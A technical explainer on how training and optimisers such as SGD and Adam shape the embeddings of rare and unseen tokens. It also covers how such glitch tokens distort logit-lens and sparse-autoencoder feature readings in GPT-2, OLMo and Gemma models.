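Training affects an unseen token's input embedding and unembedding row differently. The model looks up an input embedding only when its token appears in the text, so an unseen token's embedding keeps its random starting value or slowly shrinks toward zero. The unembedding row takes part in every prediction because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time. During training, each prediction pushes an unseen token's row a little further from the model's hidden states. All unseen tokens get nearly the same pushes, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction.

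During training, the model predicts the next token at many points in a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss for one prediction is L = −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token t. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight:

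w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The multiple η is the learning rate. Most language models are trained with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser that treats rare tokens rather differently, but the basic pattern is easiest to see with SGD.

### Input embeddings

If a token does not occur in a batch, the model never looks up its input embedding. Changing that vector would not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. Without weight decay, an unseen token's input embedding therefore keeps its small random starting values throughout training.

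Weight decay, in its common form, multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. After T steps with no gradient, the vector's length is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times what it was. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of the length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If η falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the same run, about 22% remains.

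It also matters which weights the decay applies to. GPT-NeoX and OLMo v1.7 differ in this respect, and Land and Bartolo found a third rule in OLMo v1:

| Model | Weight decay on input embeddings | Input embedding of an unseen token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo v1 | none | keeps its initial length |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX | only weights used in the current step | keeps its initial length |
| OLMo v1.7 | all weights at every step | shrinks almost to zero |

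In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, a low but non-zero vector length was still a good predictor that a token was under-trained, presumably because training had lengthened the vectors of more common tokens. In OLMo v1, Land and Bartolo could not use the input embeddings for this purpose and had to rely on the unembedding rows.

Even the input embeddings of ordinary tokens change slowly. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tracked how far input embeddings and unembedding rows moved from their starting values during the training of an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After 20,000 steps, the average similarity to the starting value was 0.87 for input embeddings and 0.56 for unembedding rows. After 10,000 steps,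 or about 20 billion tokens of text, the lengths of the input embeddings were still clustered between 0.8 and 1.0. Early in training, then, the length of an input embedding is a poor guide to whether the model has seen the token.

### Unembedding rows

The gradient for an unembedding row follows from the two formulas for logits and probabilities, zᵢ = uᵢ · h and the softmax. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

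L = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Let yᵢ be 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the log term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 if token i is the correct one. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

and, because zᵢ = uᵢ · h,

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

For a token that is never the correct answer, yᵢ is always 0, so the gradient for its row is pᵢh. SGD subtracts η times this gradient, which moves the row in the direction opposite to the current hidden state h. The size of the move is proportional to pᵢ, the probability the model wrongly assigned to the token.

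For example, if the row is (0.2, −0.1) and the hidden state is (1, 0.5), the logit is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the token's probability is 0.25, the gradient is 0.25 × (1, 0.5) = (0.25, 0.125). A step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from the row, which becomes (−0.05, −0.225). The logit for the same hidden state is then −0.1625.

If the token had been the correct answer, the gradient would have been −0.75 × (1, 0.5), the new row (0.95, 0.275) and the new logit 1.0875. The rise would have been three times as large as the fall. This ratio is (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.001, one correct appearance moves the row 999 times as far as one absence, which is how a rare token can keep a reasonable logit under SGD. Its logit stops drifting, on average, when its predicted probability matches its frequency in the text. A token that never appears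 has a frequency of zero, so its logit keeps falling, more and more slowly, as pᵢ approaches zero.

### The shared direction of untrained rows

Without weight decay, the row of an unseen token after many SGD steps is its starting value minus everything that pushed it:

uᵢ(final) = uᵢ(start) − η Σ pᵢh

The sum runs over all predictions in training, so it includes the same hidden states at the same points in training for any two unseen tokens. Their probabilities are usually similar too, which makes their sums nearly equal. If one token has a higher probability, it gets a stronger push, which narrows the gap. The rows therefore differ mainly in their random starting values. Weight decay makes the rows even more alike, because it shrinks those starting values while new pushes keep renewing the shared part.

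Researchers described this in 2021 as the "common enemy effect", because each prediction pushes the vector of every token except the correct one away from the same hidden state. Common tokens get these pushes too, but they are also the correct answer in many contexts, and each time they are, training pulls their vectors toward the hidden state in that context.

The shared direction depends on hidden states having something in common. If they pointed equally in all directions, most of the pushes would cancel. Training encourages this similarity because the gradient for the hidden state is Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)uᵢ, so the hidden states move away from the unused rows just as the unused rows move away from them. Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the model in effect learns a constant vector, present in its hidden states and matched to the unused rows, that reliably gives those tokens very negative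 logits. This fits an observation from a notebook by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, repeated by McCormick (2025), that every token in GPT-2 has a built-in prediction bias. The bias is most positive for words like "the" and "and" and most negative for many word fragments and very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp".

A token can also be well trained as an input but untrained as an output. The obvious example is the marker that opens a text, which the model reads constantly but never has to predict. In Jamba, the marker's vectors show clearly that it occurred in training, yet Land and Bartolo could not get the model to give it a probability above about 10⁻⁸.

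### Tied embeddings

In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, each token has one vector for both input and output. An unseen token's vector gets no gradient from the input side, but it gets one from the output side at every training prediction. When a user types the token, the model looks up a vector that training has shaped only to make the token unlikely as an output.

An unseen token's vector resembles the vectors of other unseen tokens, so the model may confuse them. If GPT-3 ties its embeddings as GPT-2 does, this might explain why it repeated "EStreamFrame" as "SpaceEngineers", another glitch token.

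For ordinary tokens, the input and output sides contribute unequally to the shared vector. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B model, about 70% of the total gradient on the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. The finished matrix also looks more like an unembedding matrix than an input embedding matrix. They compared a tied OLMo-1B model with an untied one, after fitting the best linear map between the matrices. The tied model's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding rows and 0.525 with its input embeddings. Ai2 trained these two models on different versions of its data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave a similar result (0.637 and 0.507).

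To test whether the imbalance in gradients causes this, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps. Similarity to the untied input embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied unembedding rows fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting. The conclusion for unseen tokens does not depend on this experiment, because their entire gradient comes from the output side.

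### What Adam changes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Leaving out some corrections for the first steps, it updates a weight by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight gets the same gradient g at every step, then m is g and √v is the size of g, so the weight moves by about η per step however small g is.

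For a token that never appears in training, SGD's updates shrink as pᵢ falls. Adam divides the gradient by √v, a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its updates barely shrink until √v becomes as small as ε. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses a simplified model with one adjustable logit per token. Under sign descent, a relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate η at every step, for as long as training lasts. In a real unembedding matrix, the gradient of the token's row is pᵢh, and the entries of h can change sign from one context to the next, so only the consistent part of the updates accumulates.

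Kar also trained small language models on artificial text, using a vocabulary of 4,096 entries, half of which never occurred in the text. The table gives the average logit over the vocabulary and the typical probability of an unused entry after training. A higher value of the setting β₂ makes Adam average squared gradients over more past steps.

| Optimiser | Mean logit | Typical probability of an unused entry |
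| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with momentum | 0.0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −8.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Adam with weight decay, β₂ = 0.95 | −16.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −46.8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |

With β₂ = 0.95, Adam gave unused tokens about a millionth of the probability that SGD gave them. Weight decay raised that probability about a thousandfold. None of these models would output an unused token in practice, so the difference matters mainly for where the tokens' vectors end up.

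The mean logit moves for a related reason. The gradients (pᵢ − yᵢ)h sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one yᵢ is 1. Under SGD, the pushes on the wrong tokens therefore balance the pull on the correct one, and the average row never moves. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that Adam breaks this balance by rescaling each token's gradient separately. In their measurements, v was roughly proportional to token frequency during training, so for the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another would take steps about 100 times larger. Rare tokens are mostly pushed away from the hidden states, so the average row drifts that way. Coupled Adam restores the balance by using the vocabulary-wide average of v for every token.

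Kar proves that the average row also stays fixed under Muon, a newer optimiser, though developers who use Muon usually still train the output layer with a version of Adam. The average row drifts under Adafactor and Lion, two other alternatives to Adam.

In an untied model, this drift alone changes no predictions, because it adds the same amount to every logit and the softmax cancels it. In a tied model, it also moves every input embedding. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, studied the drift because very large logits cause rounding errors that can ruin a training run. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters and saw large drifts at high learning rates, both with and without tying. Weight decay helped only a little. Subtracting the average row from every row after each step kept the logits centred on zero. The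 subtraction does not undo Adam's extra push on individual rare tokens, since it shifts all rows equally.

Adam also leaves tokens that do occur with too little probability if they are rare enough. When such a token finally appears, its large gradient immediately increases v, which makes the upward step smaller. During the long gap that follows, v shrinks again and the downward steps grow. In Kar's small language model with β₂ = 0.95, tokens expected less than once in 20 batches got, on average, about a fifteenth of the probability their frequency warranted. With β₂ = 0.999, the bias almost disappeared. A large training run might use 4 million tokens per batch, so once in 20 batches would be once in 80 million tokens, and far fewer vocabulary entries would be affected. It is not yet known whether the effect is measurable in large models.

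Adam amplifies the effect of rare appearances on input embeddings. With common decay rates (0.9 for the average of gradients and 0.95 for the average of squared gradients), one isolated appearance late in training moves each value in the vector by up to about 5.8 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.0018. A typical starting value is around 0.02, so about a dozen appearances that push in the same direction could move the vector as far as its starting length. This may partly explain why GPT-5 could roughly describe a spam phrase it had presumably seen only a few times.

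### Token counts in OLMo v1.7

The best test of this account comes from OLMo v1.7, for which Land and Bartolo had token counts. They compared each token's count in the first pass through the training data with two measures from the 7-billion-parameter model: the length of the token's input embedding, and the distance between its unembedding row and the average row of tokens known to be unused. Both measures correlated strongly with the counts, and the relationship held across ten orders of magnitude, not just among the rarest tokens.

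Training therefore seems to change both vectors gradually, with no natural point at which a token becomes "trained". The result for input embeddings probably depends on how OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay, since the same measure did not work in OLMo v1. The result for unembedding rows should hold in more models, because the output-side push does not depend on weight decay.

### Short vectors and long vectors

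In untied models, unseen tokens are usually expected to have short input embeddings, because these vectors start short and weight decay can only make them shorter. The very short vectors that Finke found in GPT-oss, mostly those of reserved entries and unusual bytes, fit this expectation. The unusually long vectors of some Chinese spam phrases need another explanation. These phrases may have appeared occasionally and always in similar pages, so that Adam repeatedly moved their vectors in the same direction. That is only a guess, and it would not explain why some very common English tokens also have long vectors.

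Training's effect on unembedding rows and tied embeddings is harder to predict. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The correlation was between −0.41 and −0.66 under standard Adam, so common tokens tended to have shorter vectors. It was between 0.69 and 0.87 under Coupled Adam and between 0.71 and 0.76 under SGD.

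Drift is a likely reason for the reversal. In the models trained with standard Adam, the mean of all the embeddings was 40% to 82% as long as a typical embedding, so much of each vector's length came from a component that all tokens share. Under Coupled Adam, it was at most 14% as long. Common tokens are the correct next token often enough to offset the drift, but rare tokens mostly move with it, so little lengthens their vectors when the drift is absent.

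The negative correlation does not imply that the rarest tokens have the longest vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk correlated length with raw frequency, and a few very common tokens account for most of the variation in frequency. If those tokens have short vectors, the correlation can be negative even if unseen tokens have short vectors too. Lopardo and colleagues found roughly this pattern in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In both the tied matrix and the untied unembedding matrix, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens.

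In GPT-2, odd tokens seem to have long rows. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that scaling the rows of the smallest GPT-2 to equal length reduced the scores of less interpretable tokens. A row's length thus depends on the optimiser, the weight decay and how long training has run, as well as on how rare the token is.

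### Close to the centroid, or far from it

*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up post by Rumbelow and Watkins, describes a pattern in both GPT-2 and GPT-J: the strange tokens of 2023 were close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. They had no good explanation for this, and in GPT-2 XL they found the reverse, with the strange tokens about as far from the centroid as possible. They had first suspected that the strange tokens were those with the shortest vectors, but this proved wrong, apparently in the smallest GPT-2, since they mention a 768-dimensional space.

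GPT-J does not tie its input and output embeddings, so the input embeddings of unseen tokens receive no gradient and should be short. If weight decay has shrunk them almost to zero, their distances from the centroid should all be close to the centroid's own length. The published list for GPT-J fits this explanation. Its 28 tokens nearest the centroid, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 0.0628, all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it. Untouched starting values are a less likely explanation, because each GPT-J embedding has 4,096 values, and random values of around 0.02 would give a length of about 1.3.

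GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so the vectors of unseen tokens still drift through output-side training. Each token's vector is roughly the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the individual part is small for unseen tokens. If unseen tokens have drifted about as far as the average token, they lie close to the centroid. If they have drifted much further, they lie far from it but still close to one another. This would explain the positions of these tokens in both the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, but not why the larger model's tokens would drift further.

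A token close to the centroid can also be almost impossible to print. Stollenwerk and colleagues use the fact that the average logit equals the average row multiplied by the hidden state. A token whose row lay exactly at the centroid would therefore always get the average logit. At temperature 0 the model picks the highest logit, so it could never pick that token unless all the logits were equal. A token near the centroid has almost the same problem, because its logit can exceed the average only slightly. In GPT-2 XL the strange tokens are not near the centroid, so this cannot be the general cause of failed repetition. For the same reason, methods for finding under-trained tokens in tied models compare tokens with known unused ones instead of the centroid.

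## How do such tokens distort the reading of a model's features?

Researchers often interpret a feature by listing the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. Under-trained tokens can take up many places on these lists even when they are unrelated to the feature's function. In some models their unembedding rows are unusually long, which makes their logit changes extreme. The rows also point in similar directions, so the tokens' logits rise and fall together. The logit changes don't account for how unlikely a token was to begin with, so a token can top the list and still have almost no chance of appearing in the model's output.

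### The logit lens and logit weights

A model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the hidden state after layer 8 of 12 gives " mat" the highest logit for "The cat sat on the", the first eight layers have probably determined the model's prediction.

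A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that researchers take to stand for a concept or function. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, aₖ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. At any given position, most of the activations are zero. Multiplying both sides by W_U splits the logits in the same way, so each active feature contributes aₖW_U dₖ. The vector W_U d holds the feature's logit weights, one for every token in the vocabulary:

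wᵢ = uᵢ · d

If a feature has an activation of 3 and its logit weight for " mat" is 0.5, it directly adds 1.5 to the logit of " mat". The full effect may differ because later layers may also use the feature, and the model normalises the hidden state before the final multiplication.

### How researchers use the top tokens

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied this reading to SAE features in the smallest GPT-2. With Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, they had published dashboards for more than 300,000 of these features. Each dashboard shows the texts on which the feature is most active, how often it is active, a histogram of its logit weights, and the tokens with the highest and lowest weights. For a typical feature, the histogram is roughly bell-shaped with a few outliers, and the highest outliers are often related words. For example,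 the top tokens of feature 6649 relate to statistics. Its lowest tokens have no clear theme, which Bloom and Lin describe as common.

A short list of a feature's top tokens can mislead even when all the tokens are ordinary. Judging by its top tokens, feature 89 appeared to promote strings of two capital letters after a space. When Bloom and Lin plotted the whole distribution, they found that it promotes capitalised tokens of many lengths.

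Some automatic labels also depend on these lists. Neuronpedia uses language models to write short descriptions of features. The names of two of its methods, "np_max-act-logits" and "np_acts-logits-general", indicate that the labelling model is given top logits as well as example texts. For one feature in the last layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia shows the label "first and second person pronouns" from an older method and "long" from "np_max-act-logits". The disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong, or whether the token list caused it. An automatic label can also be close to worthless. Neuronpedia describes another Gemma feature as "responses indicating unusual symbols or formatting artifacts", although that feature has no recorded activations.

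Researchers also use the top tokens to choose features for steering, or changing a feature's activation to push the model's output towards a concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) treat a feature's top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of its role. They amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether any of the 20 tokens becomes likely. One feature with top tokens such as " hair" and " Hair" passed this test, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

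In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, selecting features in this way raised the average number of a feature's top 20 tokens that appeared in the steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest setting. However, both the selection and this measure of success rely on the assumption that the 20 tokens describe the feature.

### Long rows produce extreme scores

A logit weight depends on the length of the token's row as well as its direction:

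wᵢ = |uᵢ| |d| cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the row and the feature. Suppose the feature direction is (1, 1), the row for " mat" is (0.6, 0.5), and an under-trained token has the row (2, −0.7). The scores are 1.1 for " mat" and 1.3 for the under-trained token. The row for " mat" points almost exactly along the feature, with a cosine of 0.996, whereas the other has a cosine of only 0.43. It still gets the higher score because it is nearly three times as long.

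In a large vocabulary, a small number of long rows is enough to fill much of the list. Suppose there are 50,000 ordinary tokens and a feature that favours none of them, with scores that are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 4.2 on average. If we add 100 tokens with rows twice as long, their highest score averages about 5.0, double the 2.5 expected from 100 ordinary tokens. These tokens make up only 0.2% of the vocabulary, but one of them ranks first about four times in five, and on average they take three or four of the top ten places. With rows three times as long, they take about nine. The same happens at the bottom of the list.

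Adding the 100 double-length rows hardly changes the distribution as a whole. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, rises only from 3 to about 3.05. The rows distort the reading of a feature when that reading is based only on the most extreme values.

A feature that strongly promotes a set of words gives them scores well above 5, so tokens with long rows don't displace them. The distortion should therefore be worst for features with little direct effect on the output, which are common in early and middle layers. It should also be worse at the bottom of the list if most features promote particular words without suppressing others. This may partly explain why the lowest tokens in Bloom and Lin's dashboards are so often uninterpretable, though Bloom and Lin don't test it.

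The best evidence that length matters in practice comes from the smallest GPT-2. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that many tokens with long unembedding rows are rare, including glitch tokens from the 2023 list. Many of the 141 tokens on that list never occur in a 9-billion-token collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. The team then measured how much of each row's length lies within the directions used by each of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The rank correlation between a row's full length and this projected length averaged 0.73, so longer rows tended to score higher whatever the head's function. An attention head covers 64 dimensions and a feature only one, but the same multiplication by row length affects both.

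Some researchers have dealt with the problem by hand. In one early study of about 2,000 features in a small Pythia model, the author removed several tokens with long rows before reading each feature's top tokens. The author suspected that Pythia's tokenizer never used the removed tokens.

Under-trained tokens don't have long rows in every model. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that some of GPT-2's glitch tokens have short rows. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, scored every unembedding row in GPT-OSS-120B by adding up its absolute coordinates along the matrix's main directions. The average score was 9.95, but reserved entries scored about 0.63 and a group of Chinese lottery phrases about 0.87. These rows are probably short, although a row that points along only a few of the main directions would also get a low score. If so, their tokens should stay near the middle of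 a feature's ranking and rarely reach its top ten.

### Tokens that move as a group

The worked example treats the scores as independent, but training pushes the rows of unseen tokens in a shared direction. A feature that raises or lowers the score of one of these tokens will therefore tend to do the same to the others.

To see how much this matters, let the 100 double-length rows have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one another. Their scores can then be written as

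wᵢ = 2(√0.9 · g + √0.1 · eᵢ)

where g is the same for the whole group and eᵢ differs from token to token. Both are normal draws with a standard deviation of 1, and each feature has its own g. The ordinary tokens are the same as before.

| Shared draw g | Places the group takes in the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | none |
| 1 | fewer than one on average |
| 1.5 | six or seven |
| 2 | practically all ten |

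If g is negative, the group fills the bottom of the list instead. For most features the group appears at neither end, but for about one feature in eight, g is beyond ±1.5 and the group fills most of one list. A researcher could easily mistake this for a meaningful pattern, because the same odd tokens appear together on many dashboards and look like a category that the model represents.

Dashboards for GPT-2 from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, show this behaviour. For each word in a sample text, they list the candidate tokens whose logits a feature raised or lowered most. These lists change from word to word, unlike the fixed logit weights defined above, but the unembedding rows affect both in a similar way. In "It's a question", the lowest candidates after "It's" include "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload", both at −0.565, and "teasp", a fragment of "teaspoon", at −0.571. The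 five lowest scores differ by only 0.007. Independent long rows would rarely produce scores this close, so the rows are probably very similar.

In a passage about Dick Grayson, a character from the Batman comics, the feature instead raises some of the same tokens. After "how can", "teasp" (+0.599) and "RandomRedditor" (+0.514) are among the tokens it raises most, while "Grayson" and "Dick" are the tokens it lowers most.

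Among the candidates to follow "Zombie", the feature raises "wcsstore" and "cipled" most, then "sqor". Both "wcsstore" and "sqor" are on the 2023 list of glitch tokens. The words that make sense, such as "apocalypse", "Outbreak" and "Zombies", are all among the tokens it lowers most. Anyone who read only the raised tokens would learn nothing about the feature's effect on this sentence.

When under-trained tokens fill the list of tokens a feature lowers most, they can hide the ones it really suppresses. Bloom and Lin found a GPT-2 feature, number 2896, that raises male words such as "Mr" and whose ten lowest tokens are mostly related to women. This surprised them because the two ends of a list rarely both make sense. If under-trained tokens had filled those ten places, the dashboard would not have shown that the feature also lowers tokens related to women.

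Even ordinary rows in GPT-2 point partly in the same direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a row and the mean of all rows is 0.518. A feature that points along this mean therefore raises most of the vocabulary, and the order of the list depends partly on how far each token's row extends in that direction.

### High scores for tokens the model never outputs

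A logit weight gives the change in a token's logit, but not the logit it started from. If a feature adds δ to one token's logit and leaves the others alone, the token's probability changes from p to

p′ = p·exp(δ) / (1 − p + p·exp(δ))

An unused token can rank above an ordinary one on a feature's list even though the model still won't output it. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of an ordinary token that starts at a probability of 1%. The probability rises to about 7%, which a user would notice over many responses. Suppose the feature also adds 5 to the logit of an unused token that starts at 10⁻¹², about the level Kar measured in small models trained with Adam. That probability rises only to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unused token's logit would have to increase by about 23 for its probability to reach 1%.

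In GPT-2, part of the low starting point comes from each token's built-in prediction bias, uᵢ · β. Here β is a fixed vector that the model adds to the normalised hidden state before computing the logits. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this bias tends to be more negative for longer rows, so the tokens that top a list because of their length are often the ones the model is least likely to output. Logit weights include only uᵢ · d, so they leave out this bias.

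Large negative scores can be just as unimportant. Apollo Research's dashboard shows that, after "Supreme", the feature changed the logit of "Court" by +0.004 and that of "Courts" by −0.789, while the five lowest tokens, including "teasp", all fell by about 6. The softmax cancels changes shared by all tokens, so only the differences between scores matter. The gap between "Court" and "Courts" can therefore affect what the model writes, but the fall of 6 makes practically no difference if those tokens already had almost no probability.

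Arad and colleagues' selection test avoids part of this problem because it measures the probability that a top token reaches after steering. It also uses only the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, so one ordinary word can be enough to pass. But if under-trained tokens fill the whole list, the feature may fail the test even though it steers well towards other words. Arad and colleagues do not examine how often this happens.

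Very strong steering is a partial exception. As the activation grows, the feature's direction makes up a larger share of the hidden state, and the model's output moves closer to the feature's token list. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature too much, the model repeated "hair". A feature whose list begins with under-trained tokens might likewise make the model output them, although this is harder because those tokens start out unlikely.

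### Archaic spellings in Gemma

Gemma 2 raises a harder question, because the odd tokens at the top of its lists look meaningful. Many contain the long s (ſ), a form of the letter s that English printers used until about 1800. Others, such as " Majefty" and " Monfieur", have an f in its place, presumably because software misread the long s in scanned books. These tokens turn up in feature lists on Neuronpedia whose labels have little to do with old books:

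| Automatic label | Layer | Old spellings on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| personal or reflexive pronouns | 2 | lowest: " purpoſe" −1.32, " Majefty" −1.26, " faſt" −1.21 |
| data attributes or toggles | 2 | lowest: " Houſe" −1.07, " ſeveral" −1.06, " Monfieur" −1.04 |
| "myself" | 0 | highest: " itſelf" 1.54, " Efq" 1.45, " myſelf" 1.41 |
| "long" | 0 | highest: " Efq" 1.10, " ſche" 0.96, " auffi" 0.93 |

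For another feature, the ten highest tokens on Neuronpedia's list are all old spellings. The same group of tokens can thus appear at opposite ends of the lists for different features, much like "RandomRedditor" in GPT-2. These examples aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is.

The tokens' meanings don't easily explain all of this. One feature that Neuronpedia labels "self" has " myſelf" as its highest token, but its lowest tokens include " self", " Self" and the German " Selbst". If the row for " myſelf" mainly encoded the word's meaning, it would probably be near the rows for the others, so the old spelling seems to matter more.

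Miyashita came across the same tokens by analysing the whole unembedding matrix of Gemma-2-2B with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD breaks a matrix into a ranked series of patterns. Pattern k consists of a direction vₖ in the hidden states, a list cₖ with one score per token, and a strength σₖ, which satisfy

W_U vₖ = σₖcₖ

The list cₖ therefore ranks the vocabulary in the same order as the logit weights of a feature with direction vₖ, so it can be distorted in the same ways. Miyashita took the 20 highest tokens from each of the 30 strongest patterns and computed the average cosine similarity between those tokens' rows.

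The strongest pattern in Gemma-2-2B has a strength of 409.66, compared with 107.16 for the next. Old spellings dominate its top tokens, as they do in the fifth and sixth patterns, and their rows have an average cosine similarity of nearly 0.9. The patterns are practically the same in the base model and Google's instruction-tuned version. Miyashita concludes that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised historical documents, and that this text had a dominant influence on the matrix.

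Another possible explanation is that old books were common in the text used to build the Gemma models' vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models. The tokens' rows would then resemble one another because they had all drifted in the same direction, not because the model had learned a great deal about old books. Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens containing the long s in the first Gemma models, including the German " müſſen" ("must"), and Gemma 2 kept the same vocabulary. Miyashita does not cite Land and Bartolo, and neither paper compares the two explanations, so the comparison that follows is an inference from their results.

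Several observations favour under-training. *Fishing for Magikarp* seems to have described the rows of the first Gemma models as unusually similar to one another in an earlier version, judging by text reproduced in *How Tokenizer Choices Shape Hidden Risks in Popular Language Models*. The strongest pattern in Gemma-2-2B fits this description. Its strength is 409.66, and squaring that gives the sum of the squared components of all 256,000 rows along its direction. A typical row therefore has a component of about 409.66/√256,000 = 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the second pattern. This suggests that the strongest pattern is probably close to the direction that most rows share, and training tends to move the rows of rare tokens, in particular, mostly along such a direction.

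The similarity of nearly 0.9 is also much higher than for groups of tokens that clearly share a meaning. In the same model, the similarity is about 0.27 for a group of adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably", and about 0.62 for a group of French plural adjectives. It reaches 0.75 for a group of code punctuation, much of it ending in a carriage return (an old line-break character). Land and Bartolo found that such punctuation was the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models, so it may be under-trained in Gemma too. Other leading patterns in Gemma-2-2B contain strings such as "GEBURTSDATUM" ("date of birth"), a field from a German Wikipedia template, and "UnusedPrivate". These look more like leftovers from web pages and code than categories a language model would need.

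Other observations favour Miyashita's explanation, or at least count against the idea that Gemma never saw these tokens:

- The lowest-scoring rows in Miyashita's row-by-row measure of Gemma-2-2B are mostly single characters and control characters, including duplicates that the tokenizer probably never uses. Those rows are probably short. If the old spellings were equally unused, one would expect their rows to look similar, but they have some of the largest scores in the matrix's strongest patterns.
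- A general direction for unused tokens should also attract unrelated ones, such as the stock-photo phrases that Land and Bartolo found. The top of the strongest pattern consists almost entirely of old spellings.
- In a feature from layer 24, near the end of the model, Neuronpedia lists " itſelf" at −0.65 right after two modern versions of "itself" at −0.79 and −0.78. This suggests that the row for " itſelf" contains at least some information about the word's meaning.

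Gemma most likely saw these tokens in training, but rarely. Most of training would have pushed their rows in the direction that all rare tokens share, while each appearance would have pulled a token's row towards the hidden states typical of old books. Even a small amount of old text could have been enough to separate the old spellings from other rare tokens. Google's *Model Page* (2024) puts the 2B model's training data at 2 trillion tokens, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 20 million. But Google describes the data only as coming from "a wide variety of sources", so outsiders can't count how often the old spellings occurred.

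SVD can't settle the matter because it doesn't use any real hidden states. Miyashita interprets a pattern's top tokens as those the model selects most readily when its hidden state points along vₖ. This is true only relative to other directions, and the model's hidden states may never point along vₖ. The sign of a pattern is also arbitrary, because reversing both vₖ and cₖ leaves the matrix unchanged but swaps the highest and lowest tokens. The top tokens of the strongest pattern could therefore be ones that Gemma's actual hidden states make especially unlikely.

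Miyashita suggests that a few dominant directions could make Gemma's choice of words easy to control. But if the tokens at the ends of those directions almost never appear in the output, changing the hidden state along them would mostly change scores that don't affect which words Gemma chooses.

A better test would measure how Gemma-2-2B behaves. It could start with Land and Bartolo's indicator for models with tied embeddings, which is the cosine distance between a token's row and the average row of known unused tokens:

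C(uᵢ) = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (|uᵢ| |u_ref|)

A distance near zero would suggest under-training, but not conclusively, because the indicator relies on a working hypothesis about how untrained rows behave. The next step would be to run Land and Bartolo's repetition test on each old spelling.

The most direct test would be to run Gemma-2-2B on scanned eighteenth-century books it is unlikely to have memorised and record the probability it gives each old-spelling token just before the token appears. If the model often ranks the right old spelling first and can also repeat it on request, it must have learned these tokens well, and Miyashita's explanation becomes much more plausible. If it gives them almost no probability even in the middle of an old book, under-training is the better explanation.

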